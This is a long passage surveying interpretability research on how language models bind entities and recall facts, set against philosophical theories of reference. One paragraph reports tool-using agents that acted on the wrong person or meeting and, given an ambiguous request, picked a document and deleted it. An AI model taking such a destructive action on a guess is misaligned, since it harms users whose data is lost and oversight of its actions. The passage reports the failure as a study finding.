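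The balance between the signals also depends on the model's architecture. Many models use a scheme called RoPE to encode the distance between tokens in every attention layer. Some newer models vary the scheme between layers or omit it from some. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swaps on 22 models. Position was the most common mechanism in all 13 with uniform RoPE, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in the nine with a varied scheme. Of the answers that any of the three mechanisms explained, position accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B and 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4.

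These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small networks that another group had trained with the same settings. The first used RoPE in every layer. The second did too, but alternated layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens. The third had the same alternating layers but used RoPE only in the 128-token ones. The third network relied on position about half as much, relative to the other mechanisms, as the first. A probe was also less accurate at reading an item's place in the list from the third network's activations (83 per cent against 95), while a probe for the object paired with each item did equally well on both networks.

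A network that finds things by content should have trouble when the contents are similar, and this one did. Enouen and Galhotra hid four values in a long text, each under a four-word key such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and asked the network for the value under one key.

| Network | No words shared between keys | Two of four words shared | All values under a key wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
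| RoPE in every layer | 97.0% | 84.6% | 35.0% |
| RoPE only in short-range layers | 88.2% | 57.4% | 80.8% |

The network that relied more on content was much better at collecting everything under a key, but much worse at choosing one key over others nearly identical to it. A cluster of descriptions would fail in the same way, because the more descriptions two candidates share, the smaller the difference in how well they fit the cluster.

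Models that act for people make mistakes of this kind too. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models sent emails, moved meetings and deleted documents. The models never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes used the right one on the wrong thing. For example, they wrote to the wrong Alex, or rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. When a request to delete an old launch plan could have meant any of several documents, they picked one and deleted it.

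### A vote on where to look

The formula for the three mechanisms is a weighted vote, like the cluster theory as Kripke restated it. If all three signals were descriptions, a descriptivist could claim that the theory is right about how models pick things out.

The lexical signal works like a description. It finds pie as the thing that goes with Ann, and in a text where Ann loves ale it finds ale instead. Position is harder to classify, because "second in the list" doesn't describe what a thing is like, yet in a new text it picks out whatever is second, as a description would. Even the numbers that record order may carry some content, since Dai and colleagues found that attributes of relations with similar meanings lay close together on their grid.

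The reflexive pointer comes closest to what philosophers call direct reference, in which a name stands for its bearer without describing it. It leads the model to pie whether or not Ann loves pie and wherever pie is in the list. But the pointer was made in one text and found its target in another, so it must work by matching something about the word "pie". Someone who uses the name "Cicero" for the orator still means the orator when another Cicero enters the conversation. The experiments can't show whether the pointer would also keep its target if both Pete and Joe had a pie, because every item in these texts was different.

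A file theorist can accept all of this, because how a file is found doesn't determine what it is about. Perry's teacher could look for a card by the student's home town, her subject or the card's place in the pile, and the card would still be about the woman he was looking at when he wrote it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies the file framework to AI systems, relies on Recanati's view that acquaintance relations determine what a file is about. On that view, a model can combine several cues to choose a file without changing what the file is about.

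When Gemma 2 2B processes the statement that a ball is in box Q, the activation at "Q" carries all three kinds of binding information, and experimenters can swap each kind separately. The position and lexical kinds help the model answer "Q" when the question is about the ball. The reflexive kind, which is in earlier layers, points back to the ball and helps when the question is what box Q contains. No single label plays the role that a file's identity is supposed to play. This fits Rachel Goodman and Aidan Gray's proposal that minds engage in filing, as a process, without containing files. Their proposal seems to describe these experiments better than the older view that files are particular items in the mind, since the signals explain nearly all of the model's answers and a container would add nothing to the explanation. *Files are mental particulars* (Tałasiewicz 2022) defends the older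 view. A defender of that view could identify the file with the letter "Q" in the text, where the three signals meet, but then a second mention of box Q would be a second file until something connected the two.

### Two characters at one token

All three mechanisms lead back to a place in the text that holds the information. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one place can hold information about two entities. They gave the open-weights model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each four-sentence description hinted at one of 15 traits. One character, for example, watches raindrops run down windows and collects smooth stones from riverbeds. The researchers recorded the activation at the full stop of every sentence.

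An ordinary probe assumes that the model represents "calm" in the same way wherever it occurs. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe allows for several ways. It has four classifiers, called slots, which all predict the same 15 traits but have different weights. It also has a router for each character, which decides how far to rely on each slot at a given token. For character e and activation h, the probe computes

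α_e = softmax(R_eᵀ h)
p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_{e,k} W_kᵀ h)

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. R_e holds the router's weights for character e, so α_e gives the share of each slot. W_k holds the weights of slot k, whose role was not assigned in advance, and p_e is the resulting probability of each trait. At every full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of every character the text has described so far.

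After training, one slot specialised in the character the current sentence describes and another in the previous character. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous one's well, but did much worse on earlier characters, apart from the first in the list. Over all characters and full stops, accuracy was 29.7 per cent with one slot, 47 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The weights of the current-character and previous-character slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is calm" and "the last character was calm" are nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations.

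### What the prior-entity slot is good for

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the prior-entity information. Their texts listed six characters with one trait each (Alice is tall, Bob is cool). Alice came second, followed by Bob, Carol, David and Elaine. For the question "Who came after Alice?", they made a copy of the list with Alice and Carol exchanged, so that David came after Alice. They then replaced the activations at Bob's and David's sentences in the original run with those from the copy. These sentences read the same in both lists, and only the character before each one differs. The replacement still moved the model's scores away from Bob and towards David.

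The slot also matters when the model compares neighbours. The researchers asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. When they changed the activation at "cool" so that it represented the previous character as uncool, the model was more likely to answer "yes", and the opposite change made "yes" less likely. The effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLP layers. These layers process one token at a time, so they can combine the two characters' traits only at a token where both are represented.

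Questions about one character gave a different result. The researchers asked whether anyone in the list was tall, and used a second list in which Alice had a different trait. Moving the activations at Alice's sentence between the lists changed the answer, but moving those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model had to complete "The tall character is named". A probe could read the answer from the activations at Bob's sentence, but the model didn't use that information.

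The model may simply have had a better source. Alice's own sentence was still in the text, and a model that can consult it has no need for a copy. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore turned to sentences that leave little choice:

Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

Models had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". A model reads "Alice prepares" before it reaches "food", so it has to store both facts about food at "food" or just after it. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often answered wrongly. Even a score of 75 per cent would not show that a model can do the task, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other.

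Nearly all the models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the food and can store its own fact. The difficulty therefore seems to be storing two bindings at one token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the comparison, mostly answered correctly, but their activations are not public, so how they do it is unknown. They might combine "Alice" and "prepares" into one vector, keep the two facts in separate slots, or put one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. All the models had to answer with their next token. A model that reasons in writing first can restate the sentence as four simple ones.

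Even with plain lists, models sometimes fail to use information present in their activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested 16 models on lists of eight entities, each with a task. When a model named the wrong task, a probe on its activations still identified the right one about a third of the time, compared with one in eight for guessing from the list. Shifting the activations towards the probe's prediction raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 points on average, while random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The probe was also wrong in most failures, so a good part of the problem must arise before retrieval.

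### Is it still one file?

If the activations at Bob's sentence contain a file on Alice, it is an odd one, because it helps the model identify who came after Alice but not whether she is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain respond to things they say they can't see, but they warn against taking the comparison too far. Still, if a man with blindsight reaches accurately for a cup he denies seeing, something in him carries information about that cup, even though he can't report it. So limited use doesn't by itself disqualify a file. In Recanati's hierarchy it would lower the file's rank, because a conceptual file has to make its contents available for thoughts of any kind.

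Goodsell's stricter criterion is whether the thinker can combine two pieces of information without a further premise. Probes can find Alice's trait at Bob's sentence, and the question about who came after her shows that her name has left a trace there too. But the model combines the two to conclude that the tall one is Alice only at her own sentence, not at Bob's. By this criterion, the model has only one file on Alice, at her sentence.

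More simply, the prior-entity slot could be like a cross-reference on one of Strawson's cards, with Bob's card recording that the character before him was Alice and was tall. That would explain why the model uses the slot for questions about order and conflict, which concern Bob and his neighbour, but not for questions only about Alice. It would also explain why the same trait has an almost unrelated direction in the two slots, since being tall and coming after someone tall are different properties. On this reading, the file isn't split or half locked, and what Bogdan and Lindsey found is a fact about Bob.

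## How models recall facts about a named subject

In the binding experiments, the text supplied the facts, but facts about well-known subjects, such as Obama's birthplace, come from the model's weights. Researchers have studied how models recall them mostly with short prompts that name a subject and ask for one attribute, and mostly in older models with a few billion weights.

### Restoring one activation at a time

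Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less probable. The restored run is the same as the corrupted one, except that they put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

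damage done by the noise = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
effect of the activation = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to answer there, but the effect at the name was new. It came mainly from the MLP layers. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLP and attention layers separately, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies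 to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by changing a stored fact. They treated one matrix W in an MLP layer as a table that turns keys into values. The key k for the Space Needle was the MLP's internal activation at the end of the name, averaged over texts with random beginnings. They searched for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", and then changed the matrix so that it turned k into v:

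W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. C describes how keys usually vary, and including it keeps changes to other entries as small as possible. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

This shows that changing one entry, looked up by the subject's name, is enough to change the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about where the model originally stored the fact, because a study by Peter Hase and others found that edits in other places also changed facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cites that study and therefore traces the information through the model instead.

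### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it continued with "Apple". They found that the models recall such facts in three steps.

**Subject enrichment.** The early layers add information about the subject to the activation at the last token of its name. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the activation into scores for possible next tokens, as the model does after its last layer, and took the 50 highest. They then counted how many of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. At the end of the name the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the average of the name's word vectors, before any layer had acted, it was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2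 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88 per cent, and cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. (Single neurons that respond to one entity may trigger part of this step.)

Because "is owned by" comes after the name, the early layers must retrieve many associations with Beats Music without any information about the question. Some of these may be wrong. When GPT-2 processed the name of Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the high-scoring tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

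Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier tokens across several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned by", reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect came in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation the prompt asks about before it takes in much about the subject.

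**Extraction.** Attention heads then pick out the attribute. For 68.2 per cent of prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the final position had the answer as its top-scoring token. This fell to 30.2 per cent when the final position could not attend to the name. At the name itself, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, so the heads were not simply picking out the highest-ranked token there. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since it became up to 50 per cent less frequent when the heads received the name's activation from an early layer.

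In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked a token in the name to the answer. So part of what the model stores about Beats Music is in the heads that look it up. This fits the comparison with a dot on Strawson's railway map better than the comparison with a folder.

Converting intermediate-layer activations into token scores is an approximation, especially in early layers, and the model might work differently on prompts it gets wrong. But this general account has lasted, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes recall in much the same way.

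### Cues that add up

The last step of the account needed more revision, because a single targeted extraction explains only part of how the model recalls a fact. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b. They worked out how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer, and which earlier tokens the contribution came from.

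Some heads, which they call subject heads, draw almost entirely on the name. They raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the prompt asks. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still pushed strongly for "basketball". Relation heads draw on "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, with little regard to the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also favour answers of the right type. None of these is reliable alone, but the right answer gets support from all sides. With invented scores, the sum might look like this:

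| Source of the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The Colosseum" | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "in the country of" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

This explains why wrong answers of both kinds, such as Rome and Spain, score highly in the model's output. The split is probably less clean in larger models, where Chughtai and colleagues saw signs that relation heads also depend on the subject.

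*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) found a similar sum in questions whose answer depends on a date, such as who led a country in a given year. In the four models it studied, all with public weights, the date affects the answer by two routes. In the first, the date changes the activation at the end of the subject's name to suit the year, and attention heads read the answer from there. In the second, the final position takes in the date directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for the answer that was right at the time. The effects of the two routes add up, and both routes contribute on most questions. The same name can therefore bring up different information depending on the words before it, which the 2023 account left out.

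### Opening a record or matching the cues

These results have two possible interpretations. On the file-retrieval interpretation, the model uses the name to open a record and reads off its contents, whether they are true or false. On the description-matching interpretation, the model treats the name as one cue among several and finds the entity that best fits them all.

The misplaced "basketball" looks like file retrieval because it comes out under Jordan's name even though it doesn't help answer the question. The edited Space Needle does too, since the model reads off the false claim that it is in Paris. A matching process would presumably have to weigh Paris against everything else the model associates with the name. But Meng and colleagues chose the new value partly to keep the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" the same, so they built in some of the stability that a file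 theorist would like to find.

The sums in Pythia look more like the vote in the cluster theory, but that vote settles whom a name stands for, whereas the heads in Pythia add up evidence for the next word. Rome and Spain are rival answers to a question about the Colosseum, and nothing in the experiment suggests that another building competes with the Colosseum as the subject. Additive recall is therefore poor evidence for description matching in the sense that matters here.

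The readings make clearly different predictions when the model has only a name to go on, and when a question describes someone without naming them. If attributes belong to a record under the name, the name alone should be enough to retrieve them, but if they form a cluster, the model may need some of them to find the rest. If the model works by matching, "the singer of 'Thriller'" is as good a cue as "Michael Jackson", and the model can directly retrieve whatever fits the whole question. If it uses files, it has to identify Jackson from the description before it can retrieve his record, and it might fail to combine the two steps even if it can answer a question about each one separately.

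### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the first of these predictions by controlling everything a model read about a person. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

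When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about people in the test half, and more training and larger models didn't help. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, the models answered 96.6 per cent correctly. They answered 41 per cent correctly when the wording varied but the order didn't, and 70 per cent when each person had one set of sentences shuffled five times.

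When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly from the activation just after the person's name. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the text reached the words just before the employer. By then the model had read the birth date, the university and the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had learned something like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and went to MIT works for Meta".

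This is almost pure description matching. The model finds the employer from a cluster of other facts, and a question that gives only the name doesn't supply them. The one partial exception is that the models answered 33 per cent of questions about birth dates, which supports this explanation because the birth date always came straight after the name. With the varied biographies, by contrast, the models formed something closer to a record they could look up by name.

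So the same kind of network can work in either way, depending largely on the training text. Even in varied text, attributes could remain tied to one another. When the employer always came before the city of work, a probe found the city much more easily once the model had read the employer. Without varied text, models trained on one biography per person still got 86.6 per cent right if they saw questions and answers from the start of training, although Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for the test.

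Obama is the subject of thousands of differently worded texts, so a model probably stores his attributes at his name. Someone who appears on a single web page might be more like Anya in the single-biography condition. But varying the biographies of some "celebrities" also improved the answers about people who had only one biography, which suggests that a model learns to store attributes at names in general. A real model would therefore have better records of obscure people than their own texts alone would produce.

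These experiments used synthetic texts and networks with at most 682 million weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies, arguing that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large ones do. The experiments also don't show that the record belongs to the person rather than to the name, because each invented person had only one full name. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether the record was available under a second name, as a file should be.

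### A question in two steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested what happens when a description replaces a name. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was called Lula. They ran LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

They first tested whether the description led the model to recall Wonder. They converted the activation at the end of the description into token scores and compared the score for the first token of his name with its score when the song was "Thriller". At the layer where the effect was most frequent, the right song gave the name the higher score in 71, 72 and 78 per cent of cases in the three models, against 50 per cent by chance. They then shifted the activation in the direction that raised his score,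 to see whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of cases, so larger models got better at the step from the song to the singer but not at the step from the singer to his mother.

Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The results varied widely by question type, with strong evidence of both steps in up to 23 per cent of types. These figures measure how often the effects went in the right direction, not how large they were, so they don't show that the model's answers depended mainly on this route.

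Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced through the layers how models answer two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out which entity an activation represents, they copied it into another prompt, replacing the activation at a dummy word after a list of entries such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The model then wrote the next entry. If it wrote about John Lennon, the activation counted as representing him. They also removed questions with obvious shortcuts, for example if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

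Here are the stages for the Imagine question in LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The numbers are averages over 388 questions of this kind that the model answered correctly.

| What happens | At which word | Average layer | Detected in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The activation represents John Lennon | "Imagine" | 8.9 | 56% |
| Information passes from "Imagine" to the last word | "is" | 12.8 | 86% |
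| The activation represents John Lennon | "is" | 15.3 | 41% |
| The activation represents Yoko Ono | "is" | 16.2 | 73% |
| An MLP layer's contribution favours the answer over all other tokens | "is" | 25.2 | 33% |

The early layers turn "the performer of Imagine" into Lennon, much as they enrich a name. Attention carries information about him to the last word, where the later layers get from him to Yoko Ono. The file reading predicts this order, in which the model reaches a person before it reaches a fact about that person. But in three of the other five models that Biran and colleagues tested, the answer appeared at the last word slightly earlier on average than the intermediate person. The model may not need to represent Lennon at the last word, or the method may have missed him there, since it detected him in fewer than half of the cases.

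*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes attention heads that, in two-step questions, carry information about the intermediate person or thing to the position where the model answers. According to the paper, whether a model succeeds on such questions in several languages depends on how strongly these heads contribute at that position.

### When both facts are there and the answer is wrong

Biran and colleagues also collected two-step questions, such as who the wife of the performer of "Imagine" was, that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They propose that the model identifies Lennon too late. Later layers may not hold the information about his wife, and a transformer can't go back to earlier ones.

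To test this, they took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue. For between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the word, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. They chose the layers knowing that answer, and with so many pairs to try, some of these successes may have been luck. Still, the result is good evidence that the earlier layers could often have supplied the missing fact. Finding the intermediate entity too late is probably not the only problem, because *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that higher layers often don't use that entity even when the model has found it.

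A pure matching process could also fail on such questions if the combined cues were weak. But it is hard to see why letting the early layers process Lennon again would help unless they hold something the model can look up once it has identified him.

### Reaching the answer without the person in the middle

Other results suggest that models can reach the answer without going through the intermediate person. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) found that in models with additional training, correct two-step answers went together with a direct association between the subject and the answer. For the Imagine question, this would be a link from the song to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues' filter would catch such a link if "The spouse of Imagine is" were enough to trigger it, but not if it needed the whole question.

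In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. With two steps, they saw the usual order. With four steps in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. A model that worked through the steps in order couldn't produce the answer first. They propose that shallow layers use the whole context to bring up many likely answers at once, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. In GPT-J, the weaker model, noise in the shallow layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than noise at the subject, but in Llama 3 it did much less.

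This is the best evidence for something like description matching in recall, but it is less clear that the early answer comes from matching the full description. A question that ends by asking for a capital or a language might raise the scores of a few common ones, as Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads do, and the right answer would sometimes be among them. This kind of reading is also noisiest in shallow layers, although filtering the results didn't remove the effect. Guessing broadly isn't a very good way to answer. When Llama 3 could answer each step on its own, it got 59 per cent of the two-step questions right and 41 per cent of the four-step ones. GPT-J got 44 and 19 per cent.

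Newer models are better at combining several facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent. These scores measure only the final answers, so we can't tell from them whether the models used the number 86 as an intermediate step.

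Invented facts give more control, since the combination can't have been in the model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after extra training on invented facts, failed to combine two of them, but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact learned in their original training. This may be because, as with the single biographies, a few sentences about an invented person don't create the kind of record that years of varied text create for a real one.

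In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks from scratch and asked them questions that require combining two facts. The entity linking the two facts had never played that role in training. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions, and neither of two looped transformers did better, although looped transformers pass activations through the same layers more than once and so can reuse the layers that hold the facts. Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that turn the linking entity back into the vector for its word before the next pass. Two of the three versions got almost every question right when trained to predict only the answer. When the networks were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and later fell, although they could still recall both facts.

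The successful versions give the next pass the same starting point as a question that uses the entity's name. For these networks at least, putting the name back in was enough to retrieve the facts stored about an entity, while reaching the entity by description was not.

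## Neurons and features that stand for one entity

For a model to recall facts about Obama when it reads his name, something has to connect the name to those facts. Studies of recall place this step in the early layers, during subject enrichment, but they don't identify what triggers it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single neurons that might trigger it. They call a neuron an entity cell if it responds consistently to one entity and affects recall of facts about that entity. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

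### Finding a neuron for Obama

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each one they wrote prompts that vary what the text is about, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded how strongly every MLP neuron responded at the last token of the name. Because some neurons respond strongly to almost any text, they also measured each neuron on 399 generic prompts, subtracted its average there and divided by its standard deviation. This gives a value z for each neuron and prompt. The neuron's stability score for an entity is

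S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation cover that entity's prompts. To take invented numbers, a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 15 scores only 15, because its response depends too much on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network is the candidate for that entity.

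The score doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other entities, so a neuron for famous people in general could have scored highest for Obama, Trump and Lincoln. This didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, where only three pairs among the 200 entities share a candidate. The search covered all 28 layers, but 99 per cent of that model's candidates are in layers 0 to 5, which fits well with the evidence that enrichment happens early. However, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and a standard deviation based on two values is very noisy. Testing whether the model uses a candidate requires changing the candidate's activation and seeing what happens.

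### Turning the neuron down and up

To suppress a candidate neuron, they multiplied its activation by a negative number, so that it subtracted from the residual stream instead of adding to it. With a factor of −3 on the Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities, including 26 of the 48 people and 56 of the 82 places. This is a harsher intervention than switching the neuron off, because it reverses the activation instead of setting it to zero. The result therefore shows that intervening on this neuron can block recall, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron to recall the facts.

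The opposite experiment removes the name. Yona and colleagues replaced it with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at X to the average for entities. They then changed one neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's value in the average vector, v is its usual value at Obama's name, and α is a strength they could vary. They tested this on 109 questions about the 131 entities, the ones the model answered correctly when the name was present. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable. Activating the right neuron restored the answer in 63.3 per cent of cases. The average vector alone gave 1.8 per cent, and so did the average vector with another entity's neuron. Activating several neurons at once hardly helped, since 42 of 79 entities passed the test that way and 41 passed with a single neuron.

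Changing one number has a surprisingly large effect, but two features of the test make the result look stronger than it is. First, the test used the best of nine strengths, from 1 to 200, for each entity. A strength of 200 moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the entity's name would. Second, the average vector contributes to the result, probably by representing X to later layers as a well-known thing of some kind, so the neuron only has to specify which one.

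The results for other models were weaker. In the table, a neuron counts as restoring recall if activating it, together with up to four others, brings the answer's probability to at least 30 per cent of its level when the name is present, and clearly above the controls.

| Model | Entities with selective suppression, of 200 | Entities among these with restored recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
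| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same candidate neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so instruction tuning barely changed which neurons matched which entities. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall about the control entity. These models may spread information about an entity over more neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about which entity a mention concerns lies in a small number of dimensions in the early layers, which need not correspond to any one neuron. Since all 200 entities are popular, the results provide little evidence about people who appear on only a handful of web pages.

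### Names that share a neuron

In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led the search to the same neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. These forms have few or no letters in common, so these neurons can't be matching a single spelling. An entity cell that responded to only one spelling would be of little interest to a file theorist. The test used one entity for each kind of variation, though, and in the four models from other families only 30 to 50 per cent of ten variations led to the same neuron.

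Yona and colleagues' full list of candidates shows the converse problem of one neuron for two things. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, and a reader might accept those as one country. But "Madrid" shares one with "Atlético de Madrid", a football club, and "Troy" shares one with "Helen of Troy". Suppressing the Madrid neuron harms recall about both the city and the club. In all three pairs the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured activations at the last token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to how the name ends. The ending can't fully explain the response, though, because "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons.

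The list also includes the films *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven*. A prompt such as "The origin of Cars" doesn't indicate that Cars is a film, so the neuron that responds most consistently to such prompts probably represents the word. Suppressing that neuron still harms recall about the film, so the neuron can help the model recall facts about the film without representing the film itself.

### Features for people and bridges

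Sparse autoencoders give a second way to look for representations of individuals. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some corresponded to particular people and places, such as Rosalind Franklin and San Francisco, and responded to images of them as well as to their names or descriptions in many languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge became well known because Claude began to describe itself as the bridge when the researchers raised the feature to ten times its maximum activation.

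This feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active. Such a feature may represent how closely something resembles the bridge, which would suit a descriptivist, whereas its name suggests that it represents one object. The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

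*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the neutral word "feature" for whatever an autoencoder finds, because an interpretable unit need not represent anything. Features for individuals have one advantage over entity cells. The feature for Rosalind Franklin responds to her picture and to descriptions of her as well as to her name, whereas Yona and colleagues always gave the model some form of the name when they studied entity cells.

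### Having something on someone

A different kind of feature concerns whether the model has any information on an entity at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For every feature of sparse autoencoders trained on these models, they then computed

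score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

They scored each feature on four types of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for songs as well as for players. They found a feature for unknown entities in the same way, but with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model.

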